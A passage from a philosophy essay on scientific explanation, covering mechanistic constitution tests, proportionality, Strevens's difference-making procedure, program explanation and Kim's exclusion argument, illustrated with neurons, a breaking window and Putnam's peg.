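An experimenter can check the second condition by disabling the ALML neuron and seeing whether the worm still backs away, or by stimulating the neuron with an artificial current. They can check the third by tapping the worm's head and recording from the neuron. Each condition excludes different factors. Blood flow to certain brain regions increases when people perform a mental task, so it meets the third condition. But preventing the increase would not stop people from performing the task, so Craver does not count it as a component. A beating heart is necessary for any mental task, but Craver treats it as a background condition because having someone complete a list of words has little effect on their heart.

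The test ran into trouble because Craver took its notion of change from Woodward's theory of causation. To find out whether X affects Y, Woodward requires an *ideal intervention*, which changes X without changing Y by any route that bypasses X. Nobody can do this to a whole with respect to its parts. Making the worm back away includes making some of its neurons and muscles act, since their acting is part of its backing away. The third condition therefore seems to call for an impossible experiment. And if the experiment were possible, Woodward's theory would imply that the whole *causes* the activity of its parts, which mechanists deny. They agree with the philosopher David Lewis that saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say its first half. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel sums up the complaint as one of inconsistency, since Craver borrowed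 a theory of causation to define a relation that is not supposed to be causal.

In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich answered by describing the same experiments differently. A process such as the worm's retreat has an input, the tap, and an output, the backward movement. In their view the experimenter never intervenes on the whole. The experimenter intervenes on the input or on something in the middle, and then observes something later. Four results together are enough to show that the neuron is a component:

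- When the experimenter taps the head but keeps the neuron from firing, the movement changes or does not happen.
- When the experimenter stimulates the neuron directly, the worm backs away.
- When the experimenter taps the head and the worm backs away, the neuron fires.
- The neuron's activity is of the same kind in all these experiments, and its strength falls within overlapping ranges.

The fourth requirement, *matching*, is new. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and making a neuron fire much too fast can kill it. But brushing can't kill the neuron, because it never raises the firing rate that far. Without the matching requirement, an experimenter could combine two true findings about firing rates and wrongly conclude that firing links brushing to cell death.

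If all four results hold, the experiments support a chain of ordinary causes:

input → activity of the part → output

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed that many relations between mechanistic levels amount to causal inbetweenness. Craver and colleagues adopt the idea. On their account, being constitutively relevant means lying causally between the input and the output. They add that some components will fail the test. For example, removing one of a person's two kidneys has no visible effect on the blood, because the other takes over. Another example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle will not go without it, but nobody can propel a bicycle by stimulating its bracket, and pedalling does not change the bracket.

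Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revision no longer serves the original test's purpose. They say it turns constitution into a kind of causation, so constitutive explanation is no longer a separate kind of explanation. They add that the revised test cannot be used to exclude anything, since a part that fails it may still be a component. In response to a similar complaint, Craver and colleagues say that the 2007 test was only ever a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the 2007 book still uses it to exclude things, such as blood flow.

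They also construct a case in which the revised test gives the wrong result, at least if a part lies "between" the input and the output only when an influence actually passes through it. Suppose a part responds to the input only in one set of background conditions and affects the output only in others. An experimenter who runs each experiment in suitable conditions will get all the required results, and the activity will also match. Yet no influence travels from the input through the part to the output. Holding the background conditions fixed across the experiments would expose the mistake, so the test needs tightening, but the case doesn't refute the idea of betweenness.

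The bicycle bracket is a harder case. Craver and colleagues say that it lies causally between pedalling and moving because it takes part in an event that lies between them. Baumgartner and Casini object that pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket is not causally between the two. If taking part in an intermediate event were enough, gravity and road friction would also be components of cycling. Craver's original test avoided this problem by requiring components to be parts of the thing that acts, but the revision drops that requirement.

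Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that identifies constituents by a connection to the phenomenon that nobody can break. Parts are constituents if they form the smallest set such that everything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, and if this remains true however many further causes of the phenomenon investigators discover. Each kidney counts as a constituent because it belongs to some such set. The bracket doesn't count, because whatever makes the bicycle move leaves the bracket unchanged.

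The bonds and cracks in a window are very like the bracket. They are there before the rock arrives, and the throw doesn't change them until the pane starts to break. So the mechanists' tests do not settle whether the standing condition of the glass explains its breaking, which is much the same question Skow changed his mind about between 2016 and 2018.

The *activity* of the parts is different. If components lie causally between input and output, the firing of the ALML neuron is a cause of the worm's backward movement, and so, on Skow's theory, a first-level explainer of it. Baumgartner and Casini are probably right that this makes mechanistic explanation less of a distinct kind than Craver first hoped, but it gives a plain reason why some facts about small parts explain what a large thing did.

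### Effects between levels

People often talk as if wholes act on their parts and parts on their wholes. Craver and Bechtel think that such talk can be true, but that it always combines composition with ordinary causation, and that ordinary causation never connects a whole with its own component. They exclude cases like a virus killing a general. The virus is not a component of the general, so this is ordinary causation between things of different sizes.

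A fatal heart attack does involve a component. The general's heart stops, which deprives her other tissues of oxygen and causes them to stop working. On Craver and Bechtel's account, her death consists in her body's ceasing to function and is not a further effect of it. "The heart attack killed her" is true because the heart attack caused a condition that constitutes her death.

An effect can also seem to run in the other direction, from the whole to its parts. When Hal starts to play tennis, for example, his muscle cells soon take up more glucose. Playing tennis partly consists in his nerves sending signals to his muscles. The signals make the muscles use up their immediate store of energy, and the products of that reaction allow the cells to start breaking down more glucose. Every causal step is between one part and another. It is still correct to say that Hal's cells took up glucose because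 he was playing tennis, as long as this isn't taken to mean that the game exerts an extra force on his cells.

Their analysis leaves the tennis as much an explanation as the chemistry. They assume that higher-level causes exist and that lower-level mechanisms explain how those causes work. Anyone who doubts this assumption will need another argument, because the tennis example only shows how to describe the case once we accept it.

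### How much detail is enough

Craver and David Kaplan hold that more *relevant* detail improves an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on exactly which contrast someone wants explained. Critics have often accused mechanists of believing that every added detail improves an explanation, which Craver denies. Craver and Kaplan require a constitutive explanation to reveal *something* about the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver stress that this requirement does not mean revealing everything, or imply that a model explains more whenever it describes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also records Craver's point that a complete explanation would often be unmanageable, so scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out.

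The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some explanations in neuroscience are better for leaving the mechanism out. Her main example is normalization, a calculation in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. A simplified version for a neuron in the visual cortex is

R = 100c² / (σ² + c² + m²)

where c is the contrast of the pattern the neuron prefers, m is the contrast of another pattern laid over it, and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 10. With c at 10 and no second pattern, the response is 50. Adding a second pattern with a contrast of 20 reduces it to about 17, although the preferred pattern is as strong as before. Neuroscientists have found similar behaviour in the retina and in the fruit fly's sense of smell, apparently produced by different biological means. Chirimuuta thinks the reason so many systems normalize is that it helps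 neurons with a limited range of firing rates to carry information efficiently. Details about the membranes of one species would add nothing to that.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice gave a more radical example in the same year. In one computer model of a fluid, identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide by simple rules. No real fluid is like this, yet the model reproduces how real fluids flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. They say that such a *minimal model* explains the flow only together with a demonstration that the details in which fluids differ don't affect it. They treat Fisher's argument about the sex ratio in the same way. Skow could reply as he did to Sober, by classifying the demonstration as a second-level explainer, since it shows why a few general features are enough to produce the flow.

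Craver and Kaplan's emphasis on contrasts removes much of the conflict. If someone asks why one cat's neuron gave a response of 17 rather than 50, the way that cat's cortex carries out the division is relevant. If they ask what flies and cats have in common, that detail is irrelevant and can be left out.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini took a middle position in 2016. They argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation of a general capacity leaves out details, because abstraction is how one picks out the components and organization shared by all systems with that capacity. They thus agree with Chirimuuta that omitting detail is more than a practical convenience, but they still count the result as mechanistic. Their account fits normalization well, since the equation describes a neuron, its neighbours and how they affect each other. Efficient coding instead explains why nervous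 systems have such an arrangement at all. The fluid model fits less easily, because its particles do not correspond to the parts of any real fluid. The features it shares with real fluids are more general, such as conservation of momentum in collisions.

None of this determines how far down the relevant details go. A receptor's opening makes a difference to the synapse, a protein's shape makes a difference to the opening, and the positions of atoms make a difference to the shape.

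### What makes a level the right one

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principled way to choose among the many true descriptions of a mechanism. For example, a neuron releases neurotransmitters at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation cites membranes, channels and ions. Neurotransmitters bind to receptors and open channels, sodium rushes in, the voltage change travels along the cell, and calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

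A neuron can be divided into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitters of its own. This account is true, follows the causal order, and describes organized parts, but it is useless as an explanation. Franklin-Hall asks what rule it breaks.

She finds none in the mechanists' writings. Instruments can detect the properties of a quarter of a neuron as well as those of a channel. Quarter-neurons exist in healthy animals, and their relevant properties are as stable as the whole neuron's behaviour. They also pass the mutual manipulability test, because changing a quarter changes whether the neuron releases anything, and stimulating the neuron changes the quarter. The 2021 revision does not exclude them either. Silencing the third quarter prevents the release, stimulating it causes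 the release, and it becomes active whenever the neuron does its normal work. In her view, insisting on the parts that scientists use only reports what scientists do and does not explain why they are right.

Povich and Craver can give a partial answer using Herbert Simon's idea that evolved systems tend to contain fairly independent units, whose parts interact more with each other than with their surroundings. They expect mechanisms to divide most naturally where such units meet. A channel is one such unit, but a cut a quarter of the way along a neuron doesn't fall between units, because it goes through the middle of a continuous membrane. Povich and Craver admit that not every mechanism has such units between the whole and its smallest parts. Simon's idea also doesn't determine which size of unit an explanation should use.

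That leaves what Franklin-Hall calls the levels problem and the stop problem. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's cascade requires each explanation to go exactly one level down, to the *immediate* components, but nobody can identify these without first knowing which parts are components. Even if someone could, the mechanists' own reasoning seems to push the explanation further down. They say that describing a neuron's inputs and outputs alone doesn't explain how it works, but describing its parts does. If so, it seems that describing the parts of those parts should explain more, and so on down to physics. Reductionists such as the philosopher John Bickle welcome this conclusion. They can attribute the habit of stopping earlier to the limits of human minds, which could not take in a neuron atom by atom.

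Siegel and Craver agree that mechanists must say where to stop. They note that philosophers have dealt with a similar problem about ordinary causes by appealing to proportionality, but they call it an open question how far that idea can be adapted to constitutive explanation.

Proportionality would help with some of Franklin-Hall's cases. At the far end of the neuron, the calcium channels open because the voltage across the membrane has changed. They would also have opened if another positive ion had produced the same change, so "the voltage changed" is a better description than "sodium came in", and much better than a list of atoms. But the release also depends on whether the third quarter of the neuron became active, and not on any finer detail about that quarter. Proportionality alone therefore doesn't seem to rule out the quarter-neurons, and Franklin-Hall has separately criticized using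 it to choose a level even among ordinary causes.

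## The difference-making view: the explainer is what the outcome depends on

A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* summarizes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example in 1973 to argue against reducing the higher sciences to physics. To explain why the peg doesn't go through the round hole, we need only know that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg's diagonal, about 1.4 inches, is too long for the hole. Putnam accepts that someone who knew the position of every particle in the peg and the board could, in principle, deduce the same result. But he denies that this deduction is an explanation, because it hides the few relevant facts among a mass of irrelevant ones.

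He concludes that explanation is not transitive. The particles may explain why the peg is rigid, and its rigidity helps explain why it gets stuck, but it doesn't follow that the particles explain why it gets stuck.

Putnam's point does not depend on whether people can follow the long deduction. It therefore stands even if, as Lugg and Elliott Sober have both replied in roughly these terms, a deduction that people get lost in might still be an explanation. A steel peg of the same shape as the wooden one has quite different particles, and it gets stuck too. If a carpenter planes down the wooden peg's corners far enough, it goes through. Whether a peg fits depends on its shape and rigidity, and on its particles only insofar as they affect these. On the *difference-making view*, what explains an outcome is what the outcome depends on in this way. Robertson and Wilson report that most philosophers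 of explanation have come to think that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. One reason they mention is that higher-level explanations are often more *proportionate* to what they explain.

### Proportionality

The notion of proportionality comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who illustrated it in 1992 with a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Did it peck because the triangle was scarlet or because it was red?

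Both descriptions are true, since scarlet is a shade of red. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so "scarlet" is too specific. "Coloured" is not specific enough, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo's definition of a proportional cause turns this comparison into two conditions, which go roughly as follows:

- The cause is *required*: if something less specific had been true without it, the effect would not have happened. (The triangle is coloured but not red, and the pigeon does not peck.)
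- The cause is *enough*: nothing more specific was required. (The triangle is red but not scarlet, and the pigeon still pecks.)

Redness meets both conditions, but the answer depends on how one describes the effect. If the pigeon pecks harder at brighter shades, and someone wants to know why it pecked so hard, "scarlet" may be the proportional answer.

Yablo was mainly interested in whether people's decisions cause their actions or the underlying brain states do all the causing. A person who decides to wave would probably still have waved if a few neurons had fired slightly differently, so the decision looks more proportional to the wave than the exact brain state does. The definition lets us choose between descriptions we already have, but it provides no method for getting from a full physical account of an event to the facts that made a difference.

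### Stripping down a causal model

Michael Strevens's proposed procedure for this starts from the causal influences that physics describes, which he thinks tell us very little by themselves. In *Mackie Remixed* (2007), he imagines a sultan who dies of poison while a bulky courtier stands nearby. The courtier's gravity slightly changes the paths of the molecules in the fatal reaction, so he has some causal influence on exactly how the sultan dies. But he makes no difference to *whether* the sultan dies, which is what people want to know.

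To find the difference-makers, Strevens adapts a test that J. L. Mackie published in 1974. One writes down a set of true conditions that together entail the event, and a condition counts as a cause if the others do not entail the event without it. Removing a condition means leaving open whether it holds, not supposing it false. If one removes the statement about gravity from an account of a throw, the account leaves the strength of gravity open. Gravity could then be strong enough to bring the missile down halfway, so the remaining conditions no longer entail a hit.

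Strevens also allows *parts* of conditions to be removed. In his example, the sultan's mother breaks a jar with a cannonball that weighs exactly 2 kilograms. On Mackie's test, the exact weight is a cause, because if the weight is left out entirely, the ball might weigh only 2 grams. Strevens's extended test lets us replace "exactly 2 kilograms" with "between 1 and 10 kilograms", where the upper limit is needed because she could not throw a much heavier ball. The jar must still break given this range, so only the approximate weight made a difference.

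Windows are a standard example here too. In a summary of his book *Depth*, Strevens says that a window broke because a brick hit it, and he offers this as an especially simple causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses a shattering window to explain his procedure but gives no figures. Suppose that the rock weighs 0.5 kilograms and hits the pane at 10 metres per second, and that this pane breaks whenever a rock hits it with a momentum of more than 2 kg·m/s. (With real panes, the size and shape of the rock matter as well.) The momentum is 0.5 × 10 = 5 kg·m/s, so the window breaks. A full physical account of the event would include many more details, and the table shows how the procedure treats some of them.

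| In the full account | What remains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The rock was grey, and someone threw it at noon | Someone threw a rock | Any colour and any hour would do |
| A ten-tonne lorry stood ten metres away | Nothing | Its gravity moves the rock about three billionths of a metre in a second |
| The shutters were open | The shutters were open | Otherwise the rock might not have reached the pane |
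| The rock weighed 0.5 kg and hit the pane at 10 m/s | Its momentum was above 2 kg·m/s | Any such momentum breaks the pane |
| The glass had these particular cracks and bonds | The pane breaks above 2 kg·m/s | Many other arrangements give the same threshold |

The mass and the speed need some care. If the speed stays at 10 metres per second, any mass above 0.2 kilograms is enough. If the mass stays at 0.5 kilograms, any speed above 4 metres per second is enough. But one can't loosen both figures separately, because a rock of 0.3 kilograms at 5 metres per second meets both of the looser conditions and has a momentum of only 1.5. The loosest condition that still guarantees the breakage is a joint one:

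mass × speed > 2 kg·m/s

A light, fast rock and a heavy, slow one can both satisfy the condition. The explanation leaves out the rock's mass, its speed and its actual momentum, 5. The actual momentum would belong in an explanation of why the glass flew so far across the room.

The stripped account still includes the open shutters, the weakness of the pane and the relevant laws of motion. Strevens's conditions for the broken jar also include the laws of physics, and he says he left out some necessary assumptions about the jar's structure only to save space. But Skow counts laws, and in his later theory brittleness too, only as second-level reasons. He could accept the stripped account as a good response to the question and then sort its contents by level. Strevens's procedure determines how much about the glass belongs in the explanation, which here is only a threshold, but it does not sort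 the contents by level.

### Backups

On the simplest account, saying that the breakage depended on the throw means that the window would not have broken without it. This account fails if someone else was ready to throw. In another of Strevens's examples, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while his grandmother stands by with a second one in case he misses. The jar would have broken even if the prince had done nothing, yet he plainly broke it.

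The stripping test gives the right answer. A set of true conditions that includes the prince's throw and does not mention his grandmother entails that the jar breaks. Without the throw, the remaining conditions do not entail that the jar breaks. No similar set exists for the grandmother, because it would have to include the false statement that her ball flew at the jar.

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, thinks that the test can't deal with every case of this sort. He imagines a network of five cells. Cell C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. Cell A fires at the same time as C and would have made E fire by way of B, but a signal from C keeps B silent. So E fires because of C and not because of A. But A's firing, together with the wiring and the laws governing the cells, also entails that E fires, since E would fire by way of D if C fired and by way of B if C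 didn't. Without the statement that A fired, the wiring and laws no longer entail that E fires. By the test, then, A seems to be a difference-maker too.

Strevens requires more than entailment, since every step of the deduction must follow a real causal influence. Hall responds by adding such an influence to the example. Suppose that cells give off radiation as they fire, and that A's radiation makes E fire green instead of red. Then A influences E, but doesn't affect whether E fires. Hall concludes that laws and entailments alone are not enough to separate A from C. This is a serious objection, because the procedure was meant to separate the influences that made a difference from the others.

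### Program explanation

Particular bits of rock pressed on particular bonds and broke them. The stripping leaves only the fact that the momentum was *above 2*, and that fact did not press on anything. How, then, can it explain the breakage?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered a question of this kind around 1990 by distinguishing *process explanations* from *program explanations*. Suppose that water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A process explanation cites the molecule, or small group of molecules, that started the crack by striking a bond in the glass hard enough to break it. But so many molecules move so fast in water that hot that one or another was practically certain to strike hard enough somewhere, though the boiling was not itself a further impact on the glass. Jackson and Pettit therefore say that the temperature *programs for* the cracking, and an explanation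 that cites the temperature is a program explanation. They compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that the machine will go through certain states while the electronics bring about each step.

Putnam's peg fits the same pattern. When someone pushes the peg at the round hole, particular parts of its corners press against particular parts of the rim. The peg's shape ensures that some part of its corners will press against the rim, however the person turns it.

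If the molecule that cracked the flask had gone another way, another would very soon have cracked it. Someone who knew only about the first molecule might think that the flask would have survived. The temperature therefore better explains why the flask cracked at all, although the molecule better explains why the crack started where it did. This is a good reason to doubt that whatever directly causes an outcome is its real explainer and that everything else is a summary of it, as people often assume.

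Jackson and Pettit think process and program explanations give different information. A process explanation describes what actually happened, and a program explanation describes what is common to the various ways it could have happened. In their 1992 paper on the subject, *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenicalism*, they do not rank program explanations above process explanations in general.

The temperature is hard to place in Skow's scheme. It explains why there was any impact like the molecule's, but not why that impact was a cause of the crack, which has to do with the strength of the bond. So it isn't a second-level reason. It also isn't an earlier cause of the molecules' motion, because it consists in that motion. If higher-level events can be causes in their own right, as Craver and Bechtel assume, then the heating of the water is a cause and so a first-level reason. Jackson and Pettit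 would reject this, since they think a property can be causally relevant without causing anything.

### When further detail changes nothing

James Woodward judges an explanation partly by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. Newton's law of gravitation gives a deeper explanation of a falling body than Galileo's rule that speed increases in proportion to time, because it also gives the speed on a heavier planet or far above the ground. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin-Hall and the philosopher Brad Weslake object that a description of every atom would answer the most questions, so Woodward's standard seems to favour the lowest level every time.

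Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* helps to meet this objection. Woodward's *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of comments on a book by Robert Batterman, explains it with two sets of variables, an upper-level set U and a lower-level set L, and an effect E. The lower-level variables are irrelevant to E, conditional on the upper-level ones, if:

1. some changes to U would change E;
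2. some changes to L would change E;
3. once U has a fixed value, no further change to L that is compatible with that value would change E.

In the window example, let E be whether the pane breaks, U the rock's momentum, and L its mass and speed. Mass matters, since a 0.1-kilogram rock at 10 metres per second would bounce off. But once the momentum is 5, it makes no difference whether half a kilogram arrives at 10 metres per second, one kilogram at 5, or a quarter of a kilogram at 20. Mass and speed therefore affect E only through U.

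Woodward's main example is the flow of fluids. Given a fluid's pressure, density and velocity, the Navier–Stokes equations describe its large-scale movement, and further facts about what its molecules are doing change almost nothing. The molecules still matter. If the forces between them were different enough, the equations would not hold, and the equations also need a value for the fluid's viscosity, which the molecules determine. Woodward therefore treats independence from lower-level detail as a matter of degree, and as relative to the effects being explained. The classical theory of dilute gases accounts for much of their behaviour, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain their specific heats (how much energy it takes to warm them). Outcomes can also depend on higher-level facts. A theory of cancer that mentions only genes is incomplete, because the stiffness of the surrounding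 tissue affects how tumours grow.

Conditional irrelevance is surprisingly common. In a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, Strevens points out that models of natural selection can depend on tiny differences in fitness between two variants, yet leave out nearly everything that determines which animals live and die, such as where a predator and its prey happen to be on a given afternoon. He calls such high-level behaviour *semi-detached* from its lower-level foundations. He thinks the question of why there is so much of it is as important as the problem of induction, though far fewer philosophers have worked on it.

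Conditional irrelevance shows that an explanation can omit lower-level detail without losing anything that bears on the effect, but not that including the detail makes the explanation worse. An account of every atom in the rock also fixes the rock's momentum, so it includes everything that matters. Preferring the shorter account requires the other half of proportionality, the demand for *no more* detail than the effect depends on. Sober thinks the worst one can say of extra detail is that it explains too much.

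### Disjunctions that explain badly

If leaving out irrelevant detail improves an explanation, then making it more and more abstract should improve it too, but this produces some very bad explanations.

Suppose that the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin. "It saw something red or someone tickled its chin" is less specific than "it saw something red", but it is still enough to guarantee a peck. By the two conditions above, redness is no longer required, because the pigeon would also have pecked if its chin had been tickled instead. The disjunction therefore looks like the proportional cause, even though nobody tickled the pigeon. Franklin-Hall has used a case like this to argue against proportionality. Yablo can reply that he compares a property only with more and less specific versions of itself, and that being tickled is not a way of having a colour. That seems right, but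 it depends on first deciding which properties belong together, and so on the choice of variables.

Program explanation and conditional irrelevance have the same problem. Suppose that either a rock hit the window with a momentum above 2 kg·m/s or a large bomb went off beside it. The glass is then sure to break, and no further detail affects whether it does. Still, this either-or statement is a worse explanation than the rock alone.

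Strevens has to deal with two sorts of bad disjunction, one of which comes from a logical trick. Suppose the grand vizier poisoned the sultan's wine, and a courtier had sneezed earlier that day. In the list of conditions that entail the sultan's death, we can replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two other truths: "the courtier sneezed" and "either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". Together these entail the poisoning, but neither does so alone, so the sneeze now looks like a cause of death. Strevens excludes this by requiring each step in the deduction to correspond to a causal process, and no causal process corresponds to the step from these two truths to the poisoning.

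That requirement does not exclude the bomb, because a bomb can break a window. So can a *sonic boom*, the shock wave from something that travels faster than sound. The procedure would therefore let us replace the rock with "a rock or a bomb or a sonic boom", and eventually with "something happened that was bound to break the window". Strevens prevents this by also requiring *cohesion*, which means that the different ways a condition could be true must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Rocks with momenta of 3, 5 and 8 are close in this sense, but rocks and sonic booms are not. According to a review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the best model balances generality, cohesion and accuracy.

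Hall agrees that something like cohesion is necessary. It helps to know that a rock of another colour would also have broken the window and that a much lighter one wouldn't, but it does not help to know that a bomb would have. He adds that cohesion has to apply to whole processes and not just to how they start. Two projectiles could be launched faster than sound in almost exactly the same way and still break the window through very different processes, one by hitting it and the other by narrowly missing it and breaking it with a sonic boom.

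It is less clear that physics can supply the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two nearly identical rocks on nearly the same path, one of which shatters a bottle just before the other arrives. Strevens apparently has to deny that these two processes are neighbours, or the late rock would also count as a cause. Yet he says that aircraft wings that differ in material and flexibility are neighbours. Each judgement may be correct, but it is hard to see what general rule would produce both.

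Cohesion may also exclude too much. Ecologists use the same pair of equations to describe the rise and fall of predators and prey in systems that have little in common physically, such as lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Strevens allows such explanations if they treat the physical details as a *framework*, a black box that the explanation takes for granted, but he considers them shallow when they stand alone. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations do not seem to find the explanations shallow. The problem is more striking in physics, where magnets and fluids behave in the same way near their critical points (for a magnet, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism). Physicists explain this by showing that only a few very general features matter, such as symmetry and the number of dimensions. Cohesion seems to count against this explanation,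 even though that explanation is one of the best examples of the difference-making view.

Part of Strevens's requirement still holds despite these cases. When very different things obey the same rule, people naturally want to know why, and the physicists' calculation explains it. Without such an explanation, the common rule would look like a coincidence. Covering more cases also does not by itself make an explanation better. Galileo's rule for falling bodies and Boyle's law for gases together apply to more systems than either does alone. But as Hitchcock and Woodward pointed out in 2003, the combination gives no more information than Boyle's law about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

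Hall suggests a different standard of similarity, on which causal processes count as similar when grouping them together helps people organize what they know about causes into simple and widely applicable generalizations. Rocks that break windows form a useful group in this sense, unlike "rocks or bombs". To show how organization can help, he gives a long sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. It looks like a jumble until one writes it in rows of four. The first column then contains the odd numbers, the second the powers of two, the third the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), and the fourth the primes. The new arrangement makes the sequence intelligible without adding any numbers.

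He thinks this could also solve the problem of the five cells. The chain from C through D to E is like countless other cases in which one cell makes another fire, whereas the influence of A's radiation on the colour of E is not. But if Hall is right, one cannot strip a causal model down to its difference-makers before deciding which processes are alike, because the stripping depends on that decision.

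## The reductionist view: the lowest-level causes do the explaining

Reductionists doubt that removing physical detail improves an explanation. When the window broke, each bond parted because of the forces on its atoms. A complete account of those forces seems to leave nothing for the pane's brittleness to explain, and "brittle" looks like a convenient word for many facts about cracks and bonds.

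Reductionists may be claiming that lower-level facts *explain* the breakage, that they explain it *better* than higher-level facts do, or that *only* they explain it. Arguments for the weakest claim are often mistaken for arguments for the strongest. Even the weakest is controversial, because Putnam denied that the particles in his peg explain why it gets stuck.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument for the strongest claim. His target was *nonreductive physicalism*, which holds that everything consists of matter but that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and have effects of their own. Kim (2002), in *Précis of Jaegwon Kim. Mind in a Physical World*, summarizes the argument, which needs five premises:

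1. *Supervenience*: a thing's physical properties determine all its other properties.
2. *Closure*: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
3. *Distinctness*: the higher-level property is not identical to the physical property that determines it.
4. *Exclusion*: if one thing is already sufficient to cause an event, nothing else at that time is also its cause, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two marksmen hit the same victim at once.
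5. *No routine overdetermination*: ordinary effects of higher-level properties are not like the marksmen's victim.

Suppose that a decision causes an arm to move. Closure implies that the movement also has a physical cause at the time of the decision, presumably the brain state that determines the decision. Distinctness implies that the brain state and the decision are two things, and the last two premises allow only one of them to cause the movement. Closure requires a physical cause, so the cause is the brain state rather than the decision.

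The brain state and the decision also can't form a chain in which the first causes the second and the second then moves the arm. As Kim points out in *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), the brain state determines the decision at the same moment and does not cause it. Giving the decision purely mental effects doesn't help either. Kim argues that one can bring about a higher-level property only by bringing about whatever determines it, as a bee sting causes pain by causing a state of the nervous system. He concludes that irreducible higher-level properties would be "causally, and hence explanatorily, inert".

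In the window case, the cracks and bonds, together with the impact, are sufficient for the breakage. If the pane's brittleness is something beyond those cracks and bonds, it contributes nothing to the breakage.

Kim's own solution is to deny that it is something further. He proposes a *functional reduction*. We first define the property by its causal role: to be brittle is to have some property that makes a thing snap under a modest blow instead of bending. Scientists then find what fills that role, which in this pane is its cracks and bonds. Finally, they explain how the cracks and bonds fill it, as Griffith did with his energy accounting. This pane's brittleness is then just its having those cracks and bonds, and it has exactly their causal powers. Brittleness did help to break the window, but it added nothing to what the cracks and bonds contributed. Kim thinks that beliefs and desires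 can be reduced in this way but that the felt quality of experiences such as pain cannot.

Skow's later theory faces the same issue. On this theory, brittleness is a reason why the blow caused the glass to break, not itself a cause, so it is not a rival cause to the molecules. But the cracks and bonds also explain why the blow broke the glass, so one can again ask what brittleness adds. Kim's identity would answer this question too.

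Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether Kim's argument implies that only the smallest things are causes, with the powers of minds, panes and perhaps molecules all draining into whatever lies at the lowest level. Kim's example of a vase suggests that it need not. A vase with a mass of 1 kilogram falls from a window, pushes air molecules aside and shatters on the pavement. Kim denies that the "real" causal process here runs between the molecules, because none of the vase's parts has a mass of 1 kilogram, so the whole has powers that no part has.

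Kim's argument therefore concerns levels of description, not composition. It treats two properties of the same object as competing causes, such as a pane's brittleness and its microscopic structure. It gives no reason to think that the bonds, rather than the rock, broke the window.

Kim has a further argument that comes closer to showing that only the lowest-level causes explain. Glass, chalk and cast iron are all brittle, but if their structures differ, he says, they must differ in what they cause. "Brittle" would then cover too mixed a collection to appear in scientific laws, and it would be only a word or concept, not a property that explains anything. This seems too quick, because things can differ in many of their effects and still share the one that a law describes. Surface energy and stiffness differ between materials, for example, but both are variables in Griffith's relation, so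 solids with different structures can obey the same law about how cracks weaken them.

### Which premise to give up

Kim gives up distinctness, while the emergentists of the early twentieth century gave up closure. C. Lloyd Morgan, for example, held that physical events run a different course once life is present. Even if that is true of organisms, nobody has found that a pane's brittleness makes its atoms move differently than the forces on them would make them move.

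Some nonreductive physicalists accept that higher-level effects are overdetermined. Kim finds this implausible, and it would be if every decision and its brain state were like two marksmen who happened to fire together. But either marksman could have fired alone, whereas we cannot remove the brittleness and leave the cracks and bonds as they are. Two sufficient conditions related in this way involve no coincidence, so a physicalist has less reason to avoid overdetermination than Kim suggests.

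Jackson and Pettit can grant that only the lower-level property causes the effect and still reject Kim's inference that only that property explains it. On their view, a higher-level property can also explain the effect, by ensuring that some lower-level property or other causes it. They call this a program explanation.

The fourth premise has attracted the most direct attack. List and Menzies argue in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009) that it is false as Kim states it, and that a corrected version often favours the higher level.

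### How a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one

Their main example comes from research on prostheses for paralysed people. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same average rate can come from many different sequences of firing. When a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, was the cause its intention or the exact sequence of firing that embodied the intention on that occasion?

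List and Menzies say that one property causes another if it *makes a difference* to it, which requires two things:

- In the most similar situations where the first property is present, the second is present.
- In the most similar situations where the first is absent, the second is absent.

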